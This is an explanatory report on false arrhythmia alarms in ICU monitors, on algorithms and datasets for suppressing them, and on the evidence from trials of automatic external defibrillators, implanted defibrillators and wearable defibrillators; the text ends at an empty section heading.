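This patient had a damaged conducting branch (left bundle branch block), and the QRS complexes were small in the six limb leads, so the monitor undercounted the beats and reported a slow or stopped heart. A seventh lead, on the chest, showed large enough beats, but the software did not use it. Other patients had similar false alarms. In 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms, a human reader could see QRS complexes in at least one lead. Under the American standard, manufacturers should ignore waves smaller than 0.15 millivolts. According to Drew and colleagues, manufacturers choose higher thresholds, such as 0.5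 millivolts, and may require a beat to reach that size in more than one lead.

Wide beats cause the opposite error. In a patient with a damaged conducting branch, the monitor may label a run of normal beats as a ventricular rhythm. Atrial fibrillation (AF) can lead to the same mistake when the heart beats too fast for one branch to conduct. Lehman and colleagues show one such case that set off a false VT alarm.

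Pacemakers complicate this further because paced beats are also wide. The monitors in San Francisco could detect the brief electrical spike before a paced beat, but only if a nurse had switched on a special mode. Nurses had done so for a third of the patients with pacemakers.

Movement and loose electrodes produce the most alarming traces. Each limb lead measures the voltage between two electrodes, so a right-handed patient brushing his teeth can disturb every lead that uses the right arm and leave the one between the left arm and left leg clean. Drew and colleagues found this pattern in a false VT alarm, where six leads appeared to show a rapid, chaotic ventricular rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. One clean lead also revealed the artefact in 8 of the 51 false VF alarms. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, often not the clean one, so a nurse would have had to print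 all seven to find it. An electrode that has dried out or come away from the skin produces a distinctive trace with its peaks and troughs cut off square.

Clinicians also mistake movement for VT. According to *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023), this can lead them to give rhythm drugs, perform a heart catheterisation or implant a device in a patient who needs none of these.

Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9% of false alarms, which was less than they expected. Lehman and colleagues, by contrast, attributed most false VT alarms to noise. The two findings can be reconciled, because many of the alarms in Drew's San Francisco study came from a short burst of movement in an otherwise clean recording. More than half of that study's false alarms were also for slow rhythms and runs of wide beats rather than VT or VF, and miscounting and mislabelling matter more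 than noise in those cases.

Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), researchers at GE Healthcare, which made the San Francisco monitors, replayed the recordings through a 2012 algorithm in place of the original 2003 version. In *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, they report 66% fewer false alarms and no loss of true ones. But they had first excluded 24 patients with pacemakers or a damaged conducting branch, who accounted for 81.3% of the false alarms. When they also ran the old software in its high-sensitivity mode for ten patients with small beats, the newer version's advantage shrank to 18%. Much of the problem therefore came from the patients' conditions and how staff had set the monitors, and better detection can only partly fix it.

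### Checking the ECG against the pulse

Brushing one's teeth can look like VF on the ECG, but it doesn't stop blood flow. Many monitors don't use this difference to identify false alarms. Hu (2019), in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, explains that they often base an alarm on one signal without checking the others, and gives the standard example of a VF alarm in a patient with a regular pulse.

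Two other signals are commonly available. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, shines light through the skin and registers the surge of blood at each beat. An arterial line measures pressure directly inside an artery. Software can use either to test an alarm in three steps:

1. It checks that the pulse signal is good enough to trust, for instance by comparing each pulse with the patient's usual shape.
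2. It works out the heart rate from the pulse.
3. If that rate contradicts the alarm, it suppresses the alarm.

The second and third steps are easy for a false asystole alarm, because a stopped heart cannot produce 80 pulses a minute. The first step is harder, because a patient in asystole has no pulse, and the resulting signal looks much like that of a sensor that has fallen off. The software should therefore keep an asystole alarm unless it finds a good, regular pulse.

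VT is harder still, because regular pulses can continue at a lower pressure during a real episode. A heart in VT may also pump effectively on only some of its beats, so a low pulse rate does not prove the ECG wrong. For VF, one program required ten seconds of equal ECG and pulse rates, followed by three seconds in which the ECG rate rose by at least 25% and the pulse rate fell by at least 75%.

Cross-checking also depends on having the second signal. In San Francisco, 96% of the alarms that the nurses judged had an oximeter signal, but only 28% had an arterial line signal. The oximeter is less useful for deciding on a shock, because a patient's vigorous movement may disturb both the finger clip and the ECG, and the two signals together can look like VF with no pulse.

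Drew and colleagues thought manufacturers should start with the ECG, because they could tell whether 94% of the alarms were true or false from the seven leads alone. Most research since then has still focused on combining signals, partly because public collections of recordings usually include only two ECG leads.

### The 2015 challenge

In 2015, PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, held an open competition to reduce false alarms. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes 1,250 recordings from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, taken on monitors from three manufacturers. Each recording contained the five minutes before an alarm for asystole, a very slow heart rate, a very fast heart rate, VT or VF. At least two experts had labelled each alarm. Entrants could train their programs on 750 recordings, and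 the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for the test.

The scoring treated a suppressed true alarm as five times as serious as a false alarm left in place:

Score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms suppressed, FP the number of false alarms kept and FN the number of true alarms suppressed. The hidden test contained 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. A program that kept every alarm would score 31, and one that suppressed every alarm would score 30, so neither approach scored well. The factor of five is a convention that nobody derived from patient outcomes, and one missed cardiac arrest is surely much worse than five false alarms.

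The winning team in the real-time event, led by Filip Plesinger, scored 81.39. Its program kept 92% of true alarms and removed 88% of false ones. In a second event, where programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm, the winners kept 99% of true alarms and removed 80% of false ones, scoring 85.04. Clifford and colleagues suggested that this might be acceptable for clinical use if a 30-second delay were acceptable. It is doubtful that such a delay is acceptable for ventricular fibrillation.

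VT was the hardest alarm for the leading teams. The VF results look like even weaker evidence, because the hidden test contained only six true VF alarms. Across all 1,250 recordings, 12 of the 98 alarms for VF or the similar ventricular flutter were true, compared with two-thirds of VF alarms in San Francisco. The organisers caution in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) that their selection does not represent the actual false-alarm rate of any manufacturer or hospital. Still, a gap that wide is a reason not to assume that VF alarms elsewhere are true as often as they were in San Francisco.

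The problem has remained hard in later work on the same recordings. *False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit* (2017) rebuilt the winning method and reached a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 83.8%, for a score of 75.6. The method did worst on VT and slow rhythms. In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from labelled examples) on only the last 60 seconds before each alarm. The network suppressed 65 of 158 true alarms, and Ramachandran considers it insufficient for use on its own. Its confidence was above 80% in 85 of its 117 errors. A rule that lets a machine treat whenever it is confident would not have prevented most of those errors.

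### VTaC and the results of 2025 and 2026

The challenge contained too few VT alarms to train large networks well. Lehman and colleagues therefore built VTaC, using alarms from three American hospitals and monitors from three manufacturers. They took at most five alarms from each patient record so that one person could not dominate the set, as happened in San Francisco. The labelled collection holds 5,037 VT alarms, of which 1,441 (28.6%) are true. Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2026) released a new version that adds unlabelled recordings and brings the total to more than 17,000.

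Two experts who labelled the alarms independently disagreed on 21% of them, which shows how hard the task is. Lehman and colleagues resolved most of these disagreements and dropped the alarms that remained unresolved, uncertain or unreadable, a total of 705 out of 5,742, or about one in eight. This is sensible when the aim is a clean set of answers, but it means that every score on VTaC somewhat overstates how well a device would perform at the bedside, where it must also handle unreadable recordings.

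*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reported some of the best figures. Its networks scored between 0.95 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false alarms. However, they used six-minute recordings that include the minute after the alarm, so the scores apply to reviewing an alarm afterwards, not to deciding whether to sound it.

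Two papers from September 2026 report results on the standard real-time test, which allows a program to use only the ten seconds before the alarm. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports the better score. It builds the idea behind cross-checking into the training. While the network learned to classify alarms, it also had to reproduce the patient's blood-pressure wave through a simple model of the circulation, in which the arteries fill at each heartbeat and drain through a resistance. Electrical noise has no matching pressure change, so a network that mistook noise for VT would also tend to get the pressure wrong, and the training would correct it. Once trained, the network no longer needs the circulation model.

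The model averaged 85.08 on the challenge's scale over five training runs, compared with 80.08 for the best real-time method in the original VTaC paper. It kept 95.8% of true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true. In a test set of 137 true and 345 false alarms, that means suppressing about six true alarms and keeping about 46 false ones. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also tested the effect of sensor failure. Removing the blood-pressure signal lowered the score by 1.33 points, but replacing it with random noise lowered it by 4.98, so a bad second signal can do more harm than none. Only 36% of the recordings had a blood-pressure signal.

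Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, describe a program that keeps each alarm, suppresses it, or refers it to a person for review. It scored 83.33, but they cared more about guaranteeing a limit on harm than about a high score. They required that no more than 5% of the suppressed alarms be real, and accepted a rule only if the data supported that limit with 95% confidence. In the worst of three runs on the test set, the program suppressed 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 real ones. They could almost never prove a limit of 2%, apparently because they had too few labelled alarms.

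The guarantee is also an average over all patients, and some fare worse than others. Syed and Yasaei examined this in separate runs that used the last 60 seconds before the alarm. Where the recording had no usable pulse or pressure signal, 16 of 213 suppressed alarms were real (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. Those counts come from repeated runs over the same recordings, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests, but the difference is what one would expect if the pulse or pressure signal contributes much to telling real alarms from false ones.

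The gap between the two scores means little, because Syed and Yasaei's margin of error includes the 2023 result of 80.08. Both papers show that software can now remove around three-quarters or more of false VT alarms, while also silencing a few real ones. If the network of Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues did equally well on the San Francisco alarms, it would cut that month's 3,352 false VT alarms to about 440. This would be a great relief to the nurses, but it would still leave one false VT alarm per patient every four or five days, and the network would silence about one real VT alarm in 24.

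### Stored recordings and working monitors

The designers of these programs tested them all on stored recordings. This applies to GE's newer algorithm, the challenge entries and every VTaC result. Prasad and colleagues, whose count of VT appeared earlier, also compared the monitors' alerts with those of a new algorithm retrospectively. Such tests cannot show whether the software would receive clean data in time on a busy ward, or whether staff would respond differently to the remaining alarms.

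The challenge and VTaC also contain only alarms that a monitor had already raised. A program that "keeps 96% of true alarms" misses the other 4% plus any episodes the monitor missed, and neither collection records how many of those there were. This hardly matters for building a filter, but it matters a great deal for building a device to treat VF, because automatic treatment might add most in the episodes that never set off an alarm.

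Few researchers have tried their methods at the bedside. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, equipped the monitors in a ten-bed unit with rules that combine data from several sensors. One rule was designed to detect VT that was affecting the circulation, which is closer to what a clinician needs to know than VT alone. But a unit of that size sees few dangerous arrhythmias, so it is much easier to test there whether such rules reduce false alarms than whether they are safe.

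UCSF is now preparing a larger comparison. According to UCSF School of Nursing's *Catching Cardiac Danger Earlier and More Accurately*, researchers there labelled possible VT in recordings from 5,320 ICU patients treated between 2013 and 2015. In 2024, the FDA qualified the resulting Lethal Arrhythmia Database as a medical device development tool. Manufacturers can therefore use it to develop and test ECG devices, but the qualification does not amount to FDA approval of any detector. The database is the largest of its kind labelled by clinical experts, but all its patients came from one medical centre, so a detector that does well on it still needs testing on other hospitals' monitors and patients.

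Michele Pelter, a professor of nursing at UCSF, is leading a study that compares three detectors of VT: current bedside monitors, an improved version of UCSF's signal-processing algorithm, and a new AI model. The National Institutes of Health is funding the study until 2028. Her team will use the recordings behind the database and a second group of 4,500 patients from 2024 and 2025, half in intensive care and half on a ward with continuous ECG monitoring. The second group should be the fairer test, since the team has worked with the first for years. So far the AI models have performed poorly on continuous recordings, and the researchers have tried cutting the recordings into ten-second clips. Pelter says the next challenge is to run a detector live and return its answer to a nurse within seconds.

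### One decision every ten seconds

Small error rates add up under continuous monitoring. Suppose a device classifies a patient's rhythm every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, with a specificity of 99.9%. The patient is not in a dangerous rhythm during nearly all of those classifications, so the expected number of false alerts is 8,640 × 0.001, or about 8.6 a day for each bed.

| Specificity per decision | False alerts per bed |
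|---|---|
| 99% | 86 a day |
| 99.9% | 8.6 a day |
| 99.99% | about 6 a week |
| 99.999% | one every 12 days |
| 99.9999% | one every 116 days |

To limit false alerts to one per bed every 100 days, the device could make only one such error in 864,000 decisions, a specificity of about 99.9999%. The challenge's figures of 84 to 88% are not directly comparable, because those programs were tested only on difficult moments that had already set off a monitor's alarm, whether true or false. Most ten-second stretches of ECG are much easier to classify.

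The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, meaning that an error at one moment doesn't make an error at the next more likely. The average number of false alerts would be the same without that assumption, but other results could differ. If errors were independent, the device could prevent most false alerts by waiting for two positive decisions in a row. At 99.9% specificity, both would be wrong only once in a million times, so a ten-second delay would reduce false alerts from 8.6 a day to one every 116 days.

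In practice, errors come in runs. When a patient brushes his teeth for two minutes, the movement spoils a dozen consecutive decisions, and a damaged conducting branch in the heart may cause errors for as long as the patient stays in the unit. If half of all false decisions were immediately followed by another, the two-in-a-row rule would still let through about four false alerts a day. As Syed and Yasaei point out, alarms from the same recording share a patient, a device and measurement conditions, so a thousand alarms from a few patients carry much less information than a thousand from different people. A specificity averaged over many patients can therefore hide one patient for whom the device is repeatedly wrong.

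One false alert per 100 patient-days would be an excellent rate for an alarm, but it is probably too high for an automatic shock. Over the roughly 2,000 patient-days in San Francisco, that rate would mean about 20 unnecessary shocks, while 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest of any kind. Most hospital arrests begin with a rhythm that a shock cannot treat, so the unnecessary shocks would probably outnumber the patients who could benefit by several to one.

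A device can reduce mistaken shocks by confirming that the patient has no pulse, or by giving staff a few seconds to cancel. The hospital can also attach it only to patients at high risk of VF. Each monitored bed then has the same rate of false alerts but more true ones, and other patients avoid the risk of a mistaken shock.

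## Automatic shock devices: how they decide and what hospital trials found

Most of the hospital evidence on automatic shocks comes from one automatic external cardioverter-defibrillator (AECD), the Powerheart, made by Cardiac Science. Doctors tried it on 346 patients in four studies published between 1999 and 2008. None of the studies reported a missed arrhythmia, but even combined they were too small to show how often the device would shock someone by mistake. Implanted and wearable defibrillators have much longer track records, and their designers have reduced mistaken shocks largely by making the devices slower to act.

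### From a fast rhythm to a shock

The Powerheart works from the ECG alone. A doctor enters the settings for each patient, and the device then follows a fixed sequence, which Martínez-Rubio and colleagues describe in their trial report and Cardiac Science summarised in its application to the FDA, reproduced in Innolitics' *POWERHEART AECD* (2000):

1. The device reads the ECG through the shock pads or through separate electrodes, filters out noise and looks for QRS complexes.
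2. It compares the heart rate with a threshold that the doctor has set. In the European trial, the average setting was 166 beats a minute.
3. If the doctor has switched on an optional waveform check, the device also analyses the frequency and size of the ECG waves. This helps to separate ventricular rhythms from fast rhythms that start in the atria.
4. When the rhythm meets the criteria, the device prints the trace and charges its capacitor, the component that stores energy for the shock.
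5. It keeps monitoring until the programmed delay has passed.
6. If the rhythm has recovered by then, it cancels the shock. If not, it delivers one.
7. If the arrhythmia continues, it analyses the rhythm, charges and shocks again, up to nine times. The doctor can set the energy and delay of each shock separately.

According to Cardiac Science's annual report for 2002 (*Form 10-K*, 2003), the software also chooses the type of shock, delivering a synchronised one for ventricular tachycardia (VT) and an unsynchronised one for ventricular fibrillation (VF). After nine shocks, the device stops treating until someone resets it or the patient has a full minute of non-shockable rhythm followed by a new shockable one.

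The cancellation step matters because many runs of VT stop by themselves. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004) reproduces a trace from a patient whose doctor had set a one-minute delay. The device recognised VT and charged, but cancelled the shock when the VT ended after 24 seconds. With the minimum delay of ten seconds, it would have shocked the patient before the VT stopped by itself.

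Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias compare programming the device to prescribing a drug, because the doctor decides in advance when and how it will act. The comparison is fair, but the Powerheart does not measure blood pressure or check for a pulse, so it cannot detect whether a patient in VT at 180 beats a minute is unconscious or awake and talking. With the waveform check off, it also has little basis for distinguishing VT from atrial fibrillation (AF) at the same rate, and AF that fast is not unusual in intensive care. Doctors in the European trial switched the check on for 74 of the 117 patients.

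### Automatic and advisory modes

In automatic mode, the Powerheart detects the rhythm, charges and delivers the shock by itself. In advisory mode, it detects the rhythm and charges, then prompts someone to press two buttons. If nobody presses them within a minute, it discharges the energy internally. Advisory mode therefore puts a clinician in the loop, but the patient has to wait until someone reaches the bed. In manual mode, the device works like an ordinary hospital defibrillator and the operator makes every decision.

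A smaller successor, the Powerheart Cardiac Rhythm Module (CRM), kept all three modes. The FDA cleared it in November 2001 for use by trained staff in medically supervised settings, not at home, according to Innolitics' *POWERHEART CARDIAC RHYTHM MODULE* (2001). The CRM added a pacemaker that works through the skin, for patients whose hearts beat too slowly or have stopped. An operator had to run the pacing, so the device still automatically treated only rhythms that need a shock.

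### The European trial

The first published trial was an American study, *Initial clinical experience with a fully automatic in-hospital external cardioverter defibrillator* (Mattioni, 1999). It included 79 patients, 51 of them in the electrophysiology laboratory, where doctors deliberately provoke arrhythmias to study them. The device responded to all 99 episodes of sustained fast rhythm, in an average of 22 seconds. It also advised a shock for one fast rhythm from above the ventricles, but delivered no inappropriate shocks (shocks for a rhythm that does not need one). The abstract gives a specificity of 98.8%, while Cardiac Science advertised 99.4%. The company described a larger group of 104 tested patients, which may explain the difference.

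Martínez-Rubio and colleagues then ran the larger European trial. Of their 117 patients, 51 were in intensive care, coronary care or emergency rooms. The other 66 were having electrophysiology tests or receiving an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). Two patients took part in both settings. A separate recorder stored each patient's ECG, and the investigators later compared the recordings with what the device had done.

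Over 1,240 hours, researchers counted 1,988 changes of rhythm that lasted more than a second and more than four beats. The device correctly identified all 499 rhythms that needed treatment (a sensitivity of 100%) and 1,454 of the 1,489 that should be left alone (a specificity of 97.6%). The other 35 were false detections.

These figures are less informative than they look. The investigators judged each response against the programmed settings, so the sensitivity partly measures whether the device worked as programmed. Only 115 of the 1,988 episodes lasted ten seconds or needed electrical treatment, and doctors had provoked most of those. Repeated episodes in the same patient also provide less information than the same number in different patients.

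All 35 false detections came from five patients whose ventricles were being paced. After a paced beat, the device sometimes counted the T wave as a second beat. A patient paced at 85 beats a minute would then appear to have a heart rate of 170, just above the average threshold. None of these detections led to a shock, because the investigators kept the device in advisory mode whenever they paced a patient and during all invasive procedures. This is the clearest case in the trial of human approval preventing harm, although the investigators had created the danger by pacing patients only for the study. The manufacturer already listed pacing as a contraindication.

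In ordinary use, a hospital that followed the manufacturer's advice would avoid this error by not attaching the device to paced patients, but this would exclude some people who might benefit. For example, surgeons often leave temporary pacing wires in place after heart operations, and patients with these wires can develop VF.

Movement caused fewer problems. It set off the device's alarm five times in three patients. Each time, the device corrected itself within two to four seconds, well before it could have delivered a shock even with the shortest delay. Patients could move about as much as their treatment normally allowed.

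The device treated 35 episodes, which were separate from the 35 false detections. Twelve occurred during invasive procedures and 23 on the wards. Of the ward episodes, 15 were VF, seven were VT and one was atrial flutter (a fast, regular rhythm of the atria) that had made the patient's circulation fail. All 35 episodes ended in a normal rhythm, 94.3% of them after the first shock, and there were no complications.

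The average response time of 14.4 seconds excludes any longer delay that doctors had programmed, such as 30 seconds, so a patient could have gone without blood flow for much longer than 14 seconds.

The trial was also short, with 1,115 hours of ward monitoring, or about 46 patient-days. Even if the device shocked someone by mistake once every 15 patient-days on average, there would be about a one in 20 chance of no such shocks in that time. So the absence of inappropriate shocks on the wards rules out an error rate much higher than one every 15 patient-days, but the true rate could still be bad. The manufacturer funded the trial.

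A smaller Brazilian study gives a better idea of the full delay. In *Preliminary in-hospital experience with a fully automatic external cardioverter-defibrillator*, Bento, Cardoso and colleagues (2004) describe attaching the device to 55 patients in a university hospital's emergency department. Three of them had a total of 19 episodes of VT or VF. The median time from the start of the arrhythmia to the first shock was 33.4 seconds, with a range of 21 to 65. One run of VT ended by itself after 20 seconds, and the device cancelled its shock. The first shock ended 17 of the other 18 episodes, a second shock ended the remaining one, and no patient received an inappropriate shock. Because all the episodes came from three patients, the success rate is weak evidence of how well the device would work in others.

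### The Atlanta trial and the patient with the apple

Only one randomised trial has compared AECD monitoring with ordinary care. Ali, Bloom and colleagues (2008), in *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest*, reported interim results from the Atlanta Veterans Affairs Medical Center. They recruited 192 patients between October 2006 and July 2007, assigning 95 to the CRM plus standard ECG monitoring and 97 to standard monitoring alone. More than 90% were men. Most were ward patients who could walk about, so the trial was a harder test of how the device handles movement than the earlier ones. The investigators set the device to give a single shock for VT or VF above 170 beats a minute, after a 30-second delay.

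The trial was meant to compare times to defibrillation, but couldn't because nobody in the control group needed a shock. In 3,655 hours of AECD monitoring, only one patient had sustained VT. The device shocked him 17 seconds after the rhythm had met the programmed criteria, which was 47 seconds after it began.

The one success was also incomplete, because VT returned ten seconds after the shock restored a normal rhythm. The device could not have treated the second run because the investigators had allowed only one shock. The patient survived without brain damage, though the article does not explain how the second run ended. It compares the 17 seconds with an average of 230 seconds for cardiac arrests elsewhere in the hospital, but 47 seconds would have been the fairer figure, and those other patients were not part of the randomised comparison.

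The body of the article describes two inappropriate shocks, although the abstract reports that the device monitored patients in normal and abnormal rhythms without any. One man received his while eating an apple. The AECD's trace showed VF while the ward's ordinary monitor showed a normal rhythm. His QRS complexes were unusually small, below 0.5 millivolts, which should have excluded him under the trial's rules. The article attributes the other shock to a deliberate action by the patient but gives no details. Neither man had further complications.

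The device gave two inappropriate shocks in about 152 patient-days, or one every 76 patient-days. Two shocks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 21 patient-days to one every 630. Even so, in the only trial that left the device on ordinary ward patients for any length of time, it gave more inappropriate shocks than correct ones. One possible remedy is for the AECD to check the other monitor's ECG before firing, which could have let it withhold the shock in the apple incident.

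The investigators had tried hard to avoid such errors when choosing patients. They excluded people with:

- small QRS complexes, or damage to the right conducting branch of the heart
- Parkinson's disease or a seizure disorder, either of which can shake the electrodes
- a working ICD, or a pacemaker whose signals the device counted twice
- chest lesions where the pads would go
- an instruction not to resuscitate, or a pregnancy

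For patients arriving through the emergency department, the trial also excluded anyone with dementia, delirium, agitation, psychiatric complaints, injury, inability to consent, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or pain above four out of ten. Many people in intensive care would be excluded by these additional criteria, so the trial is weak evidence about how an AECD would behave there, although a heavily sedated patient would at least move less than an awake one.

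Ten of the 95 patients had to come off the device. Its alarm had woken or disturbed four of them when their pads came loose during sleep. Two were anxious, two had irritated skin and two had adverse events, which may have been the two mistaken shocks. An AECD protects a patient only while its pads are attached, so having to remove it from one patient in ten is a limitation.

The four studies measured time in different ways, so the fastest figure does not show that the European device was the quickest to treat.

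| Study | Patients on the device | Time reported | What it measures | Inappropriate shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattioni | 79 | 22 seconds | Average response | 0 |
| Martínez-Rubio and colleagues | 117 | 14 seconds | Recognition and charging, without longer programmed delays | 0 |
| Bento and colleagues | 55 | 33 seconds | Start of arrhythmia to first shock (median) | 0 |
| Ali and colleagues | 95 | 47 seconds | Start of arrhythmia to shock (one patient) | 2 |

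A total delay of 30 to 50 seconds is still short. *In hospital cardiac arrest* (Cusnir, Tongia and colleagues, 2004) reports mock emergencies on monitored units in which staff took an average of 169 seconds to deliver a shock, compared with 38 for an AECD.

### What became of the bedside device

The Atlanta trial's investigators had planned to invite up to 3,000 patients, but the final enrolment was 192, according to the registry entry copied in Trials.co's *Automatic External Defibrillation Monitoring in Cardiac Arrest*. That is the same number as in the interim results published in 2008. The entry lists the study as completed in September 2009, with no later publication. The investigators had registered the trial in 2006 and, according to Syfrah, which also reproduces registry entries, posted results there in July 2014. With no patients added since the interim report, those results could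 hardly have settled whether the device saves time or lives.

In its report for 2002, Cardiac Science called the CRM a potential new "standard of care" and described plans to fund studies at well-known hospitals. The company also offered hospitals the device without an upfront payment if they agreed to buy a minimum number of its disposable pads. Three years later, it told investors that CRM sales "have not been material to our business thus far", though it called the results from hospitals using the device encouraging. Its annual report for 2007, *Form 10-K*, no longer listed the CRM among its principal defibrillation products.

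The company was instead promoting a conventional hospital defibrillator for skilled staff, sold through GE Healthcare. The Powerheart name remained on portable automated external defibrillators (AEDs), some of which shock without a button press once a rescuer has attached them. But the bedside AECD, with pads attached in advance, seems to have left the market, and there is no sign that hospitals use it widely today.

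It is unclear from the trials why hospitals were unenthusiastic, but the expense was probably hard to justify. In intensive care, staff are usually close enough to shock a patient quickly, so an AECD saves less time. It could save more on general wards, but VF is rare there, and a hospital would have to keep pads on many patients to treat one. The device may have made most sense for short periods of unusual risk, such as moving an unstable heart patient between departments.

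### Implanted defibrillators learned to wait

ICDs have applied the same basic idea with far more success, and cardiologists have had decades to study their errors. Their signal is cleaner, usually because it comes from a wire inside the right ventricle, so eating an apple is unlikely to cause them to misread the heart rhythm.

An ICD first measures the interval between beats. If enough intervals in a row are short, it places the rhythm in a rate zone, and the doctor can program a different response for each zone. In the slower zones, it then applies discrimination rules to decide whether the rhythm comes from the ventricles:

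- **Onset:** VT tends to start abruptly, whereas a normal heart speeds up gradually during exercise.
- **Regularity:** AF makes the intervals between ventricular beats irregular, while those in VT are usually steady.
- **Shape:** the device compares each QRS complex with a stored example of the patient's normal beat, because a beat that starts in the ventricles usually looks different.
- **Atrial rate:** if a second wire senses the atria, and the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the rhythm is almost certainly VT.

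None of these rules is perfect. VT can be slightly irregular, AF at a high rate can look regular, and a patient may develop VT while exercising. Above a certain rate, doctors usually set the ICD to treat without applying the rules, because delaying treatment of real VF would be worse than shocking a very fast atrial rhythm. Unlike the Powerheart, many ICDs can also automatically try a short burst of rapid pacing before giving a shock, which often stops VT painlessly.

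Early programming treated rhythms quickly, on the assumption that a fast ventricular rhythm was unlikely to stop by itself. MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial published in 2012, tested that assumption in 1,500 people with new ICDs who had not previously had a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia. It compared three settings:

| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
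| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | Monitor only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients with conventional settings received inappropriate treatment, either pacing or a shock, compared with 4% of those with high-rate settings and 5% of those with long delays. Appropriate treatment was also less common with high-rate settings (9% of patients) and long delays (6%) than with conventional settings (22%). Since patients in the high-rate and long-delay groups did not die more often, the conventional devices must have been treating many real arrhythmias that would have ended on their own.

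Fewer patients died with the new settings: 3.2% in the high-rate group and 4.9% in the delayed group, against 6.6% with conventional settings. Only the high-rate group's difference was statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment may have contributed to the additional deaths with conventional settings. Other research has found that heart-failure patients who receive ICD shocks are considerably more likely to die than those who do not, most often from worsening heart failure. But a failing heart also causes arrhythmias, so a shock may be a sign of decline as well as a cause of it.

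Doctors have since moved towards higher rate thresholds and longer delays. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy and implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, a thesis on choosing patients and programming their devices, briefly describes a fall in both appropriate and inappropriate ICD treatment over time. Newer detection software has also helped ICDs whose electrode lies under the skin instead of inside the heart. In a group of patients with weak hearts and no need for pacing, doctors programmed these devices to treat any rhythm of 250 beats a minute or more, and to examine the shape of the beats when the rate was between 200 and 250. About 4% of the patients had an inappropriate shock within 18 months.

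That is roughly one affected patient every 13,000 patient-days, compared with one inappropriate shock every 76 days in Atlanta. The Atlanta rate is very uncertain, and the comparison favors ICDs because hospital patients are sicker and handled more. Even after allowing for both, the gap is too large for ICD results to substitute for evidence about devices that use chest pads.

The Atlanta investigators programmed the AECD to wait 30 seconds before shocking any shockable rhythm above 170 beats a minute. A patient in VF therefore waited as long as one in VT at 175, although the VF patient had no blood flow and the VT patient might have been able to wait for a doctor. In MADIT-RIT, ICDs with the delayed settings gave slower rhythms a minute to end by themselves but still treated the fastest ones after 2.5 seconds. A future AECD would do better with a similarly graded delay, provided it could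 distinguish VF from movement that quickly.

### A wearable device that asks the patient

A wearable defibrillator is a vest with ECG electrodes and shock pads, for people who face a temporary risk of VT or VF or are waiting for an ICD. Like an AECD, it works from outside the body. Reek, Meltendorf and colleagues (2002) noted in an early report from Germany, *The Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD®) for the prevention of sudden cardiac death*, that it also treats without help from a bystander.

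Unlike an AECD, the vest warns the patient before it shocks him. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates, sounds an alarm and gives a spoken warning. A patient who is awake can hold off the shock by pressing response buttons. If he faints, he lets go, and the vest shocks him. The shock usually comes less than a minute after the vest detects the rhythm.

A patient who can understand the warning and press the button almost certainly has blood reaching the brain, whatever the ECG shows. The button therefore works for both false detections and real VT that the patient is tolerating. It doesn't require a nurse, and the man with the apple could have used it.

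A patient who sleeps through the alarm, panics or cannot find the buttons may receive a shock he did not need. A confused patient might keep pressing while his blood pressure falls, delaying a shock he needs. The buttons therefore suit people who are well enough to be at home.

VEST, the largest randomised trial of the vest, enrolled about 2,300 people with weakened hearts after a heart attack. Over three months, 1.3% of those assigned a vest received an appropriate shock and 0.6% an inappropriate one. Sudden deaths and deaths from arrhythmia were not significantly less common in the vest group, but only 12 of the 48 people in that group who died were wearing the vest at the time.

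*The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (2022), a journal editorial, argues that *VEST* may have missed a benefit because patients wore the device too little. It attributes the low use to discomfort and to frequent false alarms that interrupt sleep and cause anxiety. The response button stops most false detections from becoming shocks, but the patient still has to wake up and press it. In Atlanta, too, some patients stopped using the device because of alarms at night.

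The editorial introduced a study of a newer vest meant to solve both problems. Poole and colleagues tested the vest for a month on 130 people who already had ICDs, with its shocks and shock alarms turned off. It would have sounded a false shock alarm about once every 1,333 patient-days. This is far less often than the bedside monitors in San Francisco, which gave a false VF alarm once every 39 patient-days, although people at home are easier to monitor than people in intensive care.

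Most of the vest's improvements in comfort and noise filtering could carry over to a bedside device. The response button is harder to transfer, because many ICU patients are sedated, delirious or on a ventilator. For them, a nurse would have to answer the warning, or the device would need another sign of blood flow, such as the pressure from an arterial line.

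## Whether faster automatic shocks save more hospital patients

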